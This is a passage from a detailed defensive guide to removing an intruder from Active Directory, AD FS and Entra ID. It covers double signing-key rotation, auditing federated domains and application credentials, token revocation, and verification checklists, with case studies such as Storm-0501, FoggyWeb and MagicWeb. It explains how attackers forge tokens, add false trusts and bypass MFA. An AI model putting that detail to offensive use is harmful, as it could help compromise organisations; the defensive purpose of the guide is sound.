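A laptop that is switched off during the eviction misses the new settings, the malware scan and the restart. If 4 per cent of 5,000 laptops are off, 200 may reconnect over the following weeks, some perhaps with a working backdoor. CISA asks organisations to keep computers switched on for as long as possible during the eviction. It suggests confining those that connect later to a small, separate part of the network until staff have checked and updated them.

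Service accounts, which programs use to sign in, often have too many privileges and passwords that rarely change, according to matthewzorich. People often leave those passwords unencrypted in emails and text files. Resetting one of these passwords may stop an undocumented payroll transfer or nightly backup. ANSSI says scripts always contain user accounts, and it expects the after-effects of an eviction to last up to several weeks.

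To get the program running again, staff should give it a new password and only the privileges it needs, or use a managed service account, whose password Active Directory changes automatically. Restoring the old password could restore the intruder's access too. Staff also need to find out which computer is still trying the old password, because the attempts could come from a forgotten script or from the intruder.

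## Replacing signing keys and removing false trusts and application credentials

In the sample schedule, administrators work on the signing key, the trusts, the applications and the tokens from Monday afternoon to Tuesday noon. They start after regaining control of Active Directory and AD FS, so the intruder can no longer copy a new key as soon as it is created.

### Why one new certificate is not enough

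Replacing a signing key is called "rotation". In an emergency, administrators need to create two new certificates, because Entra ID can hold two per federated domain. Microsoft's reference page *internalDomainFederation resource type* lists a current signing certificate and a "next" one, and Entra ID accepts tokens signed with the key for either. Microsoft explained in 2020 that the old certificate deliberately keeps working after a single rotation. This gives administrators time to update relying services during an ordinary renewal, but after a theft it also lets the intruder keep forging tokens.

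Suppose the intruder has copied the private key that belongs to certificate A:

| Stage | AD FS signs with | Entra ID accepts | Token forged with A's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | A | A | Works |
| After one new certificate and an update of Entra ID | B | B and A | Works |
| After a second new certificate and an update | B | B and C | Fails |

Certificate C is a reserve, and its immediate purpose is to push A out of Entra ID. The table resembles the one for the krbtgt resets, but without the ten-hour wait. Mandiant recommends making the two replacements in rapid succession. An employee whose sign-in is interrupted can try again.

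In Mandiant's instructions, the team updates Entra ID after creating each new certificate. In Microsoft's, the team creates B and C first and sends both to Entra ID in one update. Microsoft's method is safer if the work stops halfway. Halfway through Mandiant's, every employee can sign in and Entra ID still trusts A, so nothing prompts the team to finish. Halfway through Microsoft's, AD FS is signing with a certificate that Entra ID doesn't know, so sign-ins fail and employees will report the problem to the helpdesk within minutes.

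To confirm the replacement, administrators compare thumbprints, short identifiers calculated from each certificate. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) tells them to write down the thumbprints in both AD FS and Entra ID before they start, and to check afterwards that the old one is gone from Entra ID. Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* tells them to delete the old certificate from AD FS too, because it can still be used.

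Organisations that obtain their signing certificates from a certificate authority, instead of letting AD FS generate them, need to install two new ones on every AD FS server. CISA warns against using backup certificates stored on those servers, or certificates from an authority that the intruder may have compromised. CISA's and Microsoft's instructions also cover the separate SSL certificates, which prove to a browser that it has reached the organisation's real sign-in page. The organisation should revoke and replace these after a compromise.

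### Updating every relying service

Entra ID can collect new certificates automatically, but too slowly for an emergency. According to Microsoft's reference page, it first checks for a replacement 30 days before the current certificate expires, then checks daily until it finds one. If the current certificate has eight months left, the first check is about seven months away. Administrators therefore have to send the update themselves for each federated domain in the tenant.

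Other relying services need the new certificates too. In an ordinary renewal, AD FS publishes the next certificate well before using it. An emergency rotation skips this advance notice, and Microsoft warns of an outage that lasts until every service has the new certificate. Some services read it from the organisation's federation metadata, a file in which AD FS publishes its addresses and certificates. For the rest, somebody has to send the public certificate to the service's administrators and ask them to install it.

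If an organisation has 60 relying services and 15 of them can't read metadata, updating those 15 manually at 40 minutes each takes ten hours. The delay will probably be longer, because the suppliers have their own support desks and opening hours. It makes sense to contact them before the eviction, over the secure channel, starting with the services that hold the most sensitive data. If a supplier can't act in time, the organisation can ask it to turn off single sign-on until it can.

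Each service also has to delete A. If a service installs B but keeps A, employees can sign in normally, but the intruder can still sign in with forged tokens. The double rotation removes A only from Entra ID, and Mathew stresses that a stolen key affects every service that trusts AD FS, not just Microsoft's. The organisation should therefore ask each supplier to confirm which thumbprints its service now accepts.

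### The second outage, five days later

Under the default settings, AD FS automatically promotes the reserve certificate, C, to primary after five days. AD FS always signs with its primary certificate, as a Microsoft employee explains in Microsoft's *ADFS token signing cert manual update*, so it then switches from B to C. Entra ID already accepts C, but a travel-booking service whose administrators installed only B will reject every employee's login.

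In the sample schedule, a rotation on Monday afternoon leads to a promotion on Saturday afternoon. The response team will have worked through the previous weekend and may well be off duty. Many users won't notice the fault until Monday.

An organisation can avoid this by sending B and C to every service together, if the services can hold two certificates. Microsoft suggests two other remedies. Administrators can replace the primary certificate a third time and delete the reserve, but every service then needs that third certificate. Or they can turn off automatic renewal, which Mandiant's instructions also include. They must then renew the certificate by hand before it expires and, Microsoft notes, update the cloud side every time.

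### When AD FS signs with one certificate and lists another

Manual renewal caused the mismatch, mentioned earlier, that Mathew reported in July 2026 from a Mandiant red-team exercise, in which testers act as intruders. The organisation had turned off automatic renewal, and whoever installed the new certificate had not replaced the expired one in the AD FS configuration database. Employees could still sign in, and the mismatch caused no visible fault. Entra ID rejected tokens signed with the listed certificate's key but accepted one that the testers forged with the live key in the name of a Global Administrator.

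An inventory error can cause key rotation to miss a stolen certificate. If the database lists an old certificate, Z, while AD FS signs with the stolen one, A, a responder who relies on the database will record Z's thumbprint as the one to remove. The responder will then confirm that Z is gone and close the task without anyone having checked for A.

After any rotation, administrators should compare the thumbprints in these places:

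- the AD FS configuration, which should list B as primary and C as secondary
- the certificate store on each AD FS server, where A should no longer appear
- the published federation metadata, which should contain B and C
- the settings of every relying service, including each federated domain in Entra ID
- a token from a fresh test sign-in, which should carry B's signature

The first three come from Mathew, who advises against treating any one of them as the truth. Administrators have to register a certificate in AD FS as well as install it on the server. If Event 385, a warning about a certificate's validity, appears in the AD FS logs after a manual rotation, it may indicate a mismatch.

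Mathew describes the underlying configuration as common in large organisations, but the finding comes from one exercise, so it's unclear how many of them have the mismatch. The comparison is still worth making because it's quick.

### Comparing federated domains with an approved list

A new signing key does not affect a trust that the intruder added. To find one, administrators compare every domain in the tenant with an approved list. They should compile this list from contracts, change records and the people who run the identity provider, because a list exported from the tenant would include the intruder's additions. For each domain, it should give:

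- whether Entra ID checks passwords itself or sends users to an outside identity provider
- the address of that identity provider and of its sign-in pages
- the thumbprints of both signing certificates
- whether Entra ID accepts the identity provider's word that a user has passed MFA

Responders have to read the live settings of federated domains because the audit log doesn't show which setting changed when somebody edits an existing domain. According to Mandiant, the log names only the domain and the account. Mandiant advises investigating and removing any domain that nobody can explain.

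A certificate that an intruder has added to a genuine domain is harder to remove. Tenable's *Federation Signing Certificates Mismatch* says Microsoft offers no direct way to remove only the second certificate. Tenable, which sells security scanning software, finds it easiest to disable the domain's federation or remove the domain, after saving the evidence. Replacing the signing certificate twice should also work, because the two new certificates fill both of the domain's places and leave none for the intruder's. This works only for the domains that administrators update, and a tenant with three federated domains has six places to check.

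The MFA setting determines whether the forged claim in the day 11 example succeeds. By default, Entra ID accepts the outside identity provider's report that MFA was completed. Administrators can instead make Entra ID reject such reports and always carry out MFA itself. A forged token would still get the intruder past the first step, but the employee's phone would then receive a prompt. This restriction is useful during an eviction if employees have already registered a second factor with Entra ID.

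Mandiant also recommends checking cloud-only accounts for an ImmutableID, which a forged token could match. If an account has one, administrators should delete the account and create it again.

The same comparison applies to AD FS itself, where an intruder may have added an outside identity provider as a trusted source.

### Storm-0501 and false trusts without AD FS

Criminals now add false federation trusts too. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a group that attacked US school districts with ransomware in 2021 and was adding federated domains to victims' tenants by 2024. The group's more recent victim was a large company whose subsidiaries had their own Active Directory domains and cloud tenants.

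The group already controlled Active Directory. It tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but MFA and conditional access stopped it. In a second tenant, it found an account used by a program that held the Global Administrator role and had no registered second factor. The group reset the account's password in Active Directory, and the synchronisation software copied the new password to the cloud. The group then signed in and registered its own second factor.

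Straight after gaining full access, the group added a federated domain linked to a tenant it owned, which let it forge tokens for almost any user. It then copied the company's data out of Azure, deleted much of what was stored there, including backups, and demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

The victim was synchronising password hashes, so Entra ID checked passwords itself and the attacker did not need a signing key from AD FS. An attacker can therefore add a false trust even if an organisation has never used federation or has stopped using it. Such an organisation can review its trusts easily, because it has no approved federated domains and any it finds are suspect. If the victim had only reset the administrator's password and removed the unfamiliar second factor, the added domain would have kept working.

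Octo Tempest, the group in Microsoft's recovery playbook, also adds false trusts. At least two criminal groups have therefore used a method that defenders once associated with intelligence services. Microsoft does not report how many victims either group has attacked this way.

### A new check in Entra ID, and how to switch it off

When Mandiant wrote its white paper, a token from any federated domain could sign in a user of any other domain in the same tenant. By default, Entra ID now compares the domain the token came from with the domain in the user's account name and blocks the sign-in if they don't match (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft first applied this check to domains added since December 2025 and planned to extend it to older ones by the end of August 2026.

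With the check in force, a newly added domain like Storm-0501's is much less useful, because its tokens don't work for accounts in the company's real domain. The check doesn't help if the intruder has stolen the real domain's key or added a second certificate to that domain, since the token's domain then matches the account's. It also compares only root domains, so a subdomain counts as part of the domain above it.

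Administrators can weaken the check, sometimes for legitimate reasons, such as a merger that left staff signing in through another company's identity provider. *Strengthen federated sign-in security* (2026), from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists the options. One turns the check off completely. Another protects only accounts in federated domains, which would have left Storm-0501's victim exposed if Entra ID checked passwords for all the victim's domains.

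An intruder could make the same change, because the Hybrid Identity Administrator role is enough both to create a false trust and to switch off the check. Responders should add this policy to the settings they review. If they find an exception, they should ask who requested it and which users depend on it. After they restore the default, the sign-in log will show a specific error for each blocked attempt. These attempts may come from a forgotten business arrangement or from the intruder.

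### Application credentials, permissions and owners

An organisation may have hundreds of applications, so Mandiant's audit script picks out those that have both a high-risk permission and a credential. Credentials can be attached to the application's definition or to its service principal, so administrators have to check both.

Responders can't identify the intruder's credential from its entry in Entra ID, which shows the credential's identifier, type, and start and end dates but not the secret value. Mandiant adds that the sign-in log records the address an application connected from, but not which credential it used. In the earlier example of a backup application with two secrets, the log might show sign-ins from two addresses without showing which secret was used from each.

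If the owner isn't sure which credential is genuine, the safest repair is to create a new one from a clean workstation, move the backup program to it and delete all the others. This may break a forgotten second server that was using the original credential, but it avoids having to guess which one to keep.

Application permissions need the same review, because the intruders sometimes added new ones. Microsoft's 2020 guidance highlights permissions to read every mailbox, change privileged users or add service principals that can edit the directory. Administrators should start with applications that can change other accounts or applications, since an intruder who still controlled one could use it to undo the rest of the cleanup.

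An application's owners can usually add credentials to it, so an intruder who has made a compromised account an owner could add a new secret after the clean-up. Each application should have owners who still work for the organisation, know that they own it and can explain what it does.

Some service principals belong to applications from other organisations. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) warns that the developer's tenant holds the credentials for such an application, outside the customer's control. Conditional access policies don't apply to the application's sign-ins, so the customer can't restrict them to certain network addresses. If the developer may have been compromised, the customer has to remove the application's permissions or the application itself. An organisation that develops an application for others should warn its customers if an intruder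 added a credential to the application's definition, because the intruder can use that credential to reach their data too.

Microsoft's own services also appear in each tenant as service principals. Attackers may be able to use credentials configured on these service principals, according to documentation reproduced in Entra Diff's *Agent Optimization* (2025), so administrators should investigate any they find.

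CISA's *Remove Malicious Enterprise Applications and Service Account Principals* calls for permanently deleting any application the intruder created. An ordinary deletion leaves the application in a list of deleted items. CISA also tells organisations to replace secrets that a compromised service principal could read in Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for passwords and keys. It advises starting with the secrets the service principal retrieved, followed by the others in the same vault and then those elsewhere in the organisation's cloud.

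Since June 2026, Microsoft has turned on a setting called App Instance Lock by default for new applications (Microsoft, 2026), which makes one version of this attack harder. The lock stops anyone outside the developer's tenant from changing an application's sensitive properties, including the credentials it signs in with. With the lock on, an intruder in a customer's tenant could not add a secret to the customer's copy of a supplier's backup application. Existing applications did not get the lock automatically, and owners can turn it off, so the manual review is still necessary.

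### Revoking refresh tokens last

An intruder who can still forge tokens can replace a revoked refresh token within seconds, so the final revocation has to come after the other repairs. It should cover every user in the tenant, because the intruder could have forged a token in anyone's name. Employees then have to sign in again on their phones and computers, and those in federated domains sign in with tokens signed by the new key.

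Published guidance differs slightly on when to revoke tokens. In its 2021 guidance, CISA recommends revoking them after repairing administrator accounts but before reviewing applications. Mandiant recommends removing the false application credentials before revoking tokens, which is safer because some applications can change user accounts and help an intruder sign in again. An organisation that has already revoked tokens after the key rotation can revoke them again after the application review, though each employee will have to sign in once more.

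Revocation does not take full effect immediately. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) explains that nobody can revoke access tokens, which last an hour by default. According to CISA's *Block and Reissue Tokens*, this is because they have no record in a central database that an administrator could cancel. If the team revokes all refresh tokens at noon, an access token issued at 11:55 still works until 12:55. An intruder with administrator rights could use that time to add another credential, so the team should compare the trusts and application credentials with the approved lists again an hour after the revocation.

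Third-party services keep their own sessions, and revoking sessions in Entra ID does not end those that began with an AD FS token. The organisation has to ask each supplier to sign everyone out, preferably in the same message as the request to delete the old certificate.

### Which repair ends which access

| Intruder's access | Repair that ends it | When the access stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens forged with the stolen signing key | Install new certificates and delete the old one at every relying service | Service by service, as each deletes the old certificate |
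| Tokens from an added domain | Remove the domain | At the next sign-in |
| Tokens signed with a certificate added to a genuine domain | Overwrite both certificates or end the domain's federation | At the next sign-in |
| A credential added to the organisation's own application | Delete the credential | When existing access tokens expire, usually within an hour |
| A stolen credential for a supplier's application | Remove the application or its permissions | When existing access tokens expire |
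| Refresh tokens | Revoke them for every user | When existing access tokens expire |
| Secrets that a compromised application could read | Replace the secrets | When the systems they open reject the old ones |
| Mailbox folders opened to all users | Remove the permission | Once the change takes effect |

The last row covers a method that Mandiant saw in use. The intruder had made a mailbox readable by everyone in the organisation, then signed in daily as an ordinary user and downloaded the new messages. Mandiant suggests checking the inbox and top-level folder of every mailbox first, then all the folders of any mailbox that looks suspicious.

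### Old instructions that no longer run

Many published instructions for these repairs rely on two sets of administration commands, the MSOnline and AzureAD modules for PowerShell, which Microsoft has since retired. Microsoft scheduled MSOnline's retirement for April and May 2025, according to *Action required*, a post on its Entra blog (krbash, 2025). The AzureAD module was to stop working from mid-October that year (krbash, 2025, *Important Update*). The replacements are the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK and Microsoft Entra PowerShell. Entra PowerShell has a compatibility mode that runs most old AzureAD scripts with small changes.

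Microsoft's 2020 guidance, Mandiant's white paper and parts of CISA's March 2025 instructions use the retired modules. CISA published its instructions weeks before the first retirement began. Microsoft's emergency rotation page uses the replacement modules.

A team that follows the old instructions could lock employees out and leave the intruder's forged tokens working. The commands that create certificates run on the AD FS server and still work, but the command that updates Entra ID fails. AD FS would then sign with B while Entra ID accepted only A. Administrators should install the new modules on their clean workstations and test the scripts before the eviction begins.

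## Checking that the intruder is gone

The eviction sequence ends with staff confirming that they have finished every task, but this does not always mean the intruder is shut out. CrowdStrike's *Early Bird Catches the Wormhole*, which draws on the security company's own investigations of the SolarWinds intruders, describes victims that had reset every password, including those of service accounts, and had reset krbtgt twice. The intruders soon returned and largely resumed what they had been doing. Some administrators had "reset" their passwords to the ones they already had. These resets would have been marked complete on a task list, but trying the old passwords would have revealed that they still worked.

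### What each kind of evidence can prove

An organisation can collect evidence that staff completed each task, that old credentials now fail, and that no unexplained activity follows.

Completion records, such as change logs and settings compared with an approved list, can prove that staff did the planned work on the systems they knew about, but not that the plan covered everything. Even if staff reset 99 per cent of 5,000 passwords, 50 old ones still work, and the intruder may need only one.

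A failed sign-in with an old credential is stronger evidence because it tests the result of the work, but it proves only that one service refused one credential at that moment. Defenders also can't test a credential they don't have. They may have the retired signing key and some old passwords, but they don't have the private key behind a certificate the intruder added, or the value of a secret the intruder added to an application. For those, they have to read the live settings and confirm that the entry is gone.

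Monitoring is the only one of these methods that can reveal access nobody suspected, but a quiet period is weaker evidence that the intruder is gone than it seems. Suppose leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that the intruder still has access. An intruder with access would have a 50 per cent chance of using it in the next 60 days, and monitoring would catch 70 per cent of those who did. Monitoring would therefore have a 65 per cent chance of finding nothing even if the intruder still had access, so 60 quiet days reduce the leaders' estimate only from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. If the intruder were certain to use any remaining access in that time, the same quiet period would reduce the estimate to about 7 per cent.

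### CISA's verification questions

Before an agency leaves the eviction phase, CISA wants it to answer five questions:

- Have staff completed every task on every system and account it applies to?
- Have they taken computers that still need work off the network?
- Have they installed all missing critical and high-severity patches, especially on computers they had to reinstall?
- Do the organisation's central monitoring tools now receive records from its cloud services?
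- Can it monitor highly privileged cloud accounts and service principals?

The questions about patches and unfinished computers are easy to overlook after a long weekend. A reinstalled computer may be missing years of updates and could let the intruder back in through an old flaw.

An organisation can answer all five questions without trying an old credential. The victims in CrowdStrike's account might have answered yes to all of them, so an organisation should add its own tests.

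### Testing the old credentials

The most important test is whether every relying service rejects the retired signing certificate. Administrators should first read the list of certificates that each service accepts, or have the supplier confirm it in writing. For the most sensitive services, authorised testers can also, with the supplier's agreement, try to sign in to an unprivileged test account using a token signed with the retired key.

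A token saved from before the rotation is no use for this test because it has expired, and a service would reject it even if it still trusted the old certificate. The testers should also check that the same account can sign in normally with the new certificate, in case the service refused the account for an unrelated reason. They need to test the certificate that AD FS was actually signing with, which, as Mathew found, may not be the one in its database.

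CrowdStrike checked for reused passwords by comparing the hash of each account's current password with the stored hashes of its earlier ones. The victim's Active Directory was supposed to reject any of an account's last five passwords, but it applies that rule only when a user changes a password by entering the old one, not when an administrator resets it. A hash comparison finds exact reuse but misses a change from "Spring2020!" to "Summer2020!". The intruders could exploit such predictable changes because they had also copied old password hashes. Randomly generated passwords avoid both exact reuse and predictable changes.

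Other tests need some preparation before the eviction:

- **krbtgt:** record the time of each reset, then check that every domain controller shows the second one.
- **Refresh tokens:** leave a test phone signed in before the revocation. It should ask for a new sign-in once its access token expires.
- **Application credentials:** keep a copy of a genuine secret before deleting it, then confirm that Entra ID refuses it.
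- **Remote access:** try to connect from outside with a test account that has a valid password but no registered second factor.

The last test is to list the accounts that have no second factor, which would have revealed the weakness in another of CrowdStrike's cases. After being evicted, the intruders tried several accounts on the victim's VPN but were stopped by wrong passwords or a new MFA requirement. Then they found an account that had no second factor and whose password they knew. The VPN displayed a link for setting up a second factor, so they registered their own and connected.

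The intruders also signed in to the victim's file transfer servers with valid accounts. Some of these accounts belonged to the victim's customers and were in a separate directory, so resetting Active Directory passwords would not have affected them.

### Three break-ins at one think tank

Volexity had to remove the SolarWinds intruders from the same think tank three times. According to Volexity's *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), the intruders wanted the email of selected executives, policy experts and IT staff, and generally came back for it every week. Satter's *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months* (2020) reports that the work lasted from late 2019 to mid-2020.

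In the first incident, Volexity found several backdoors and other tools that had kept the intruders hidden for years. Volexity removed the intruders, but they returned. It attributes the second break-in to a flaw in the control panel of Microsoft Exchange, the think tank's mail server. Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* (2023), an excerpt from a WIRED article, instead describes a backdoor that the intruders had planted three years earlier and never used before. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," Volexity's president, Steven Adair, told the magazine. The intruders may have used both the Exchange flaw and the old backdoor.

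CISA's question about patches would have covered the Exchange flaw if a patch was available by then. An unused backdoor is harder to find because it produces no traffic. CrowdStrike had some success with a log that Windows servers have kept by default since the 2012 version. It records which accounts used each server and from where, going back up to three years. Investigators took an account the intruders were known to have used recently and found that it had connected from an unusual computer two years earlier. This led them to more compromised systems, some still running malware from that time. A similar search at the think tank might have found the old backdoor before the intruders needed it.

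Near the end of the second incident, the intruders opened a mailbox protected by Duo, an MFA product. The mail server's logs showed a correct username and password but no request for a second factor. Duo's logs showed no sign-in attempt. The intruders had used the forged cookie mentioned earlier, made with a secret the webmail server shared with Duo.

The cleanup missed the shared Duo secret, which a password reset doesn't change. Investigators discovered the theft by matching webmail sign-ins to Duo's records, much as they can detect a forged token by matching cloud sign-ins to AD FS records. To keep intruders from using a stolen secret, the think tank needed a list of all the secrets its systems shared, so that staff could replace them. Volexity doesn't say when the intruders took the Duo secret. If they took it during the second incident, replacing it after the first would not have helped.

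The third break-in came through Orion in June and July 2020. Volexity noticed suspicious commands on the mail server and irregularities in how phones synchronised their mail. It traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds server but couldn't establish how the intruders had got in, partly because restarts had erased evidence from the computers' memory. Earlier clean-ups could not have removed the backdoor because SolarWinds had not yet shipped it, so a clean result in January did not rule out a break-in that summer.

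Monitoring the Orion server's outside connections offered the best chance of catching the intrusion. The server was looking up addresses under a domain unrelated to its work, and a rule that flagged any destination not on a short approved list would probably have caught this. The intruders had also added their own devices to the list of phones allowed to synchronise certain mailboxes. Responders should compare that list with the phones employees have.

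### FoggyWeb and the replacement key

The think tank's intruders got around the parts of the network that responders had repaired. The same group also developed AD FS malware that can make a key rotation useless. Microsoft's *FoggyWeb* (2021) describes a backdoor that the group was using by April 2021, about four months after the SolarWinds campaign became public.

FoggyWeb runs inside the AD FS program and has the same permissions, so it can decrypt the token-signing key. It waits for the intruder to send web requests to addresses that resemble those of pictures on the organisation's sign-in page, and does not initiate contact itself. One type of request returns the signing key disguised as an image file, another returns the AD FS configuration, and a third lets the intruder run further programs on the server.

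Microsoft doesn't report that the group ever collected a replacement key this way. But FoggyWeb gets the key from the live AD FS configuration when the request arrives, so it would presumably return the new key too.

A search for servers contacting suspicious addresses could easily miss FoggyWeb, because the intruder starts each exchange and the request looks like an ordinary visit. Responders can instead look for a file in the AD FS program folder with the same name as a Windows component that belongs in a different folder. Comparing the folder with a clean installation of the same version would show the extra file. Responders need to either make this check or rebuild the servers from clean software before they create the new key.

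They should also check for CVE-2026-56155, the permissions flaw described earlier, because it could expose the new key too. Microsoft's *90-Day Reminder* tells administrators to look in the AD FS logs for Event 1132, which means the permissions need attention. The automatic correction doesn't cover Windows Server 2012 or 2012 R2, so administrators have to correct the permissions on those versions by hand.

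### MagicWeb, which needs no stolen key

In August 2022 Microsoft described MagicWeb, a tool that let the group sign in as any user without having the signing key. The intruders, who already had administrator rights on the AD FS server, changed a configuration file so that AD FS loaded their altered copy of one of its own components. AD FS then worked normally unless someone presented a user certificate containing a particular hidden marker. In that case it skipped its usual checks, including MFA, and issued a token for whichever user the intruders had chosen.

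AD FS issues this token itself and signs it with the current key, so replacing the key makes no difference. A test of the retired certificate would pass, and a cloud sign-in would probably have a matching issuance record. Microsoft assessed that the group probably installed MagicWeb during an ongoing compromise, possibly to keep its access while the victim tried to repair its systems.

HSToday reports that the victim noticed strange authentication requests and called in Microsoft. Investigators collected the certificates that users were presenting and found some that no trusted authority had issued. These contained two unusual identifiers in the field that lists what a certificate is for. The team made its own certificates with the same identifiers to reproduce the attack, then traced the behaviour to the altered component.

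Microsoft suggests several checks that could have found it sooner:

- With detailed logging turned on, AD FS Event 501 lists the purposes in each certificate. Administrators can compare them with the purposes that the organisation's own certificate system issues.
- Administrators can look for program files without a Microsoft signature, both in the AD FS folders and in the shared Windows store from which AD FS loads components. The genuine component has a type of signature that many tools don't display, so a file that looks unsigned needs a second check.
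- Antivirus scans should include both places. Many organisations exclude the AD FS folders because scanning slows the servers down.

Searching for known malicious files would not have been enough, because the group customises its tools for each victim and Microsoft therefore published no file fingerprints for MagicWeb. The responders removed the altered files, moved the customer off AD FS completely and set up additional monitoring. MagicWeb appeared to be in limited use at the time, so most organisations will never encounter it, but a victim of this group should still do the checks, which take little time on a handful of servers.

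### Findings that don't fit the known intruder

Responders may also remove one intruder and miss another. Microsoft's *One intrusion, two cyberattackers* (2026) describes a ransomware investigation that began as routine. Microsoft's responders linked much of the activity to a group the company calls Storm-2603, but they also found custom backdoors that didn't match that group's methods. A second, unrelated intruder was in the network at the same time, and each made the other harder to detect.

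If the responders had attributed everything to the ransomware group and removed only its tools, the other intruder might have stayed. Investigators should therefore list the findings they can't attribute to the known intruder or to a legitimate user, and try to explain each one before closing the case. One example is an unfamiliar application credential. At one victim, CrowdStrike found a new secret, valid for more than ten years, on a built-in Microsoft application for managing staff.

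### The report to leadership and the decision to reconnect

CISA requires the agency to report to its senior leaders after verification on what staff have done, what they still have to do, and how much risk remains. The report should include risks that the agency has to assume because its records can't rule them out. A useful report might list 200 laptops that are still missing, one supplier that has not confirmed it deleted the old certificate, and a lack of logs for the first 197 days of the intrusion. Leaders can act on these details more easily than on a general rating of "medium".

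They then decide whether to reconnect to the internet. CISA sets no numerical threshold and says the decision depends on their confidence in the work. It also warns that discoveries during the eviction may add tasks. Leaders will be under pressure to reconnect on the fourth day, so they should agree beforehand which failed checks would keep the network offline.

No report can eliminate the remaining risk. Goldstein, a senior CISA official, wrote in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that the guidance would help organisations "reduce the likelihood" of an intruder keeping a foothold.

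CISA wants close monitoring in the hours, days and weeks after reconnection, because this intruder had shown "extreme patience". The security team can test its alerts by harmlessly making changes an intruder would make, such as adding a credential to an unused application. If no alert arrives, a previous week without alerts is little evidence that the intruder is gone.

### Sixty days of work on administrator accounts

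CISA allows 60 days after reconnection for a further round of work on administrator accounts, while other work continues. Agencies have to plan it first and test what it might break, because CISA expects it to take considerable effort and disrupt business. The work includes:

- giving dedicated workstations to the administrators who don't have them yet
- turning on Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored sign-in secrets, where the hardware supports it
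- limiting remote desktop connections to named administrators, mostly from their dedicated workstations
- granting powerful rights only for a limited time and after a second factor
- removing unnecessary services, accounts and internet access from domain controllers

These changes also make monitoring more reliable. An intruder with a stolen administrator password looks like any other administrator when 30 people can administer a domain controller from any computer at any hour. If only five people can do so, from five known workstations and for two hours at a time, a connection from anywhere else is an immediate warning. CISA says that analysing how and how frequently administrators normally act is often the only way to detect an intruder who uses the same tools.

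### A sign-off list

Someone who didn't do the repair should check the evidence for each claim below. If the evidence is incomplete, the report to leadership should list that claim as an open risk.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Relying services reject the stolen signing key | Every service's list of accepted certificates omits the old one, and the most sensitive services refused a test sign-in |
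| The intruder cannot copy the new signing key | Staff rebuilt the AD FS servers from clean software before creating the key, the permissions on the value that protects it are correct, and every later read of that value has an explanation |
| AD FS issues tokens only after a proper sign-in | Its program and configuration files match a clean installation, and its logs contain no unknown certificate purposes |
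| No false trusts remain | The live settings in Entra ID, AD FS and every other relying service match the approved list, including after the last token revocation |
| No planted application credentials remain | A named owner has accounted for every credential, and staff have investigated any on Microsoft's own applications |
| Old Active Directory tickets fail | Every domain controller shows the second krbtgt reset, and the wait between resets exceeded the ticket lifetime |
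| Old passwords fail | A hash comparison found no reuse, and the reset covered separate directories and local accounts |
| Nobody can bypass MFA | Staff replaced the secrets shared with the MFA product, its records match the sign-ins, and every remote user has a registered factor they recognise |
| Old sessions have ended | Test devices had to sign in again, and suppliers confirmed that they signed everyone out |
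| No unfinished computer is on the network | The inventory shows each computer as checked and patched, or isolated |
| Monitoring would detect a return | Harmless test changes triggered alerts, and the logs arrived from every identity provider and cloud service |
| No unexplained activity remains | Investigators have explained every finding and every alert since reconnection |
| Leaders have accepted the remaining risk | They signed a report that lists unfinished work, missing logs and the date of the next review |

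## Protecting signing keys after the rebuild

An intruder with administrator rights on a rebuilt AD FS server could copy its new token-signing key just as they could the old one. An organisation that keeps federation can run AD FS as Tier 0 and also move the key into an HSM. An organisation that gives up federation and manages its users in the cloud no longer needs its own signing key, but it depends more on the cloud provider's keys and checks.

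### AD FS run as Tier 0

An organisation that runs AD FS as Tier 0 guards its AD FS servers as strictly as its domain controllers. Mathew recommends restricting who can administer them, requiring dedicated workstations for that work, and keeping it separate from the administration of ordinary servers. Mathew also recommends running AD FS under a managed service account, but notes that this doesn't directly protect the signing key.

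This design is the least disruptive because every relying service stays connected as before. It makes key theft less likely but does not limit the damage if an intruder reaches the server, and it relies on staff following the rules for years. Microsoft's incident responders call federated identity providers an "administrative blind spot" and say that servers running identity software often have weaker protection than domain controllers.

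In one of Microsoft's cases, an intruder took over a server that synchronised users between business systems and was open to the internet without MFA. The intruder found the credentials of an account with Global Administrator-level rights, which led to the compromise of the whole tenant. Microsoft therefore advises treating every system involved in sign-in as Tier 0, not just domain controllers and AD FS servers, and keeping the logs of all these systems for two years or more if possible.

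### What an HSM prevents

With an HSM, AD FS sends the device the hash of each token and gets back a signature. The private key stays inside the device. Mathew says this completely blocks the method Mandiant's testers used to recover a working key from the server's storage.

An intruder who controls the AD FS server can use the HSM to sign a token for any user. The HSM receives only a hash, so it cannot distinguish a genuine token from a false one. But it prevents the intruder from copying the key, so they lose the ability to sign new tokens when the organisation retakes the server. They could use a copied key until every relying service rejected the old certificate.

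The intruders may still have tokens they signed during those 72 hours and dated for later use. The HSM has no access to the dates, and the signature doesn't show when the device made it. The organisation should therefore replace the key after such an intrusion, even though nobody could have copied it.

Many HSMs can log each signature, so investigators can compare those logs with the AD FS logs. If AD FS logged 40,000 tokens in a day and the HSM logged 40,003 signatures, the three extra signatures would need an explanation. AD FS also signs some other messages, so investigators would first have to learn how much the two counts normally differ. This comparison would not reveal MagicWeb, malware that makes AD FS itself issue false tokens, because those tokens would appear in both logs.

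An HSM also doesn't protect against a false federation trust, because the intruder signs with a different key. The NSA noted in 2020 that some intruders had created their own keys, service principals or a fake single sign-on system. Microsoft's responders point out that a Domain Name Administrator can add a federated domain, so the organisation has to protect holders of that role as well as its Global Administrators.

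Administrators should generate the signing key inside the HSM, because if they import one that AD FS created in software, copies may survive on the old server or in its backups. In the draft NIST guidance *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) write that any backup should be as well protected as the key in use.

AD FS does not automatically renew keys held in an HSM, so administrators have to renew them by hand and check each time for the certificate mismatch that Mathew found.

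### Managing users in the cloud

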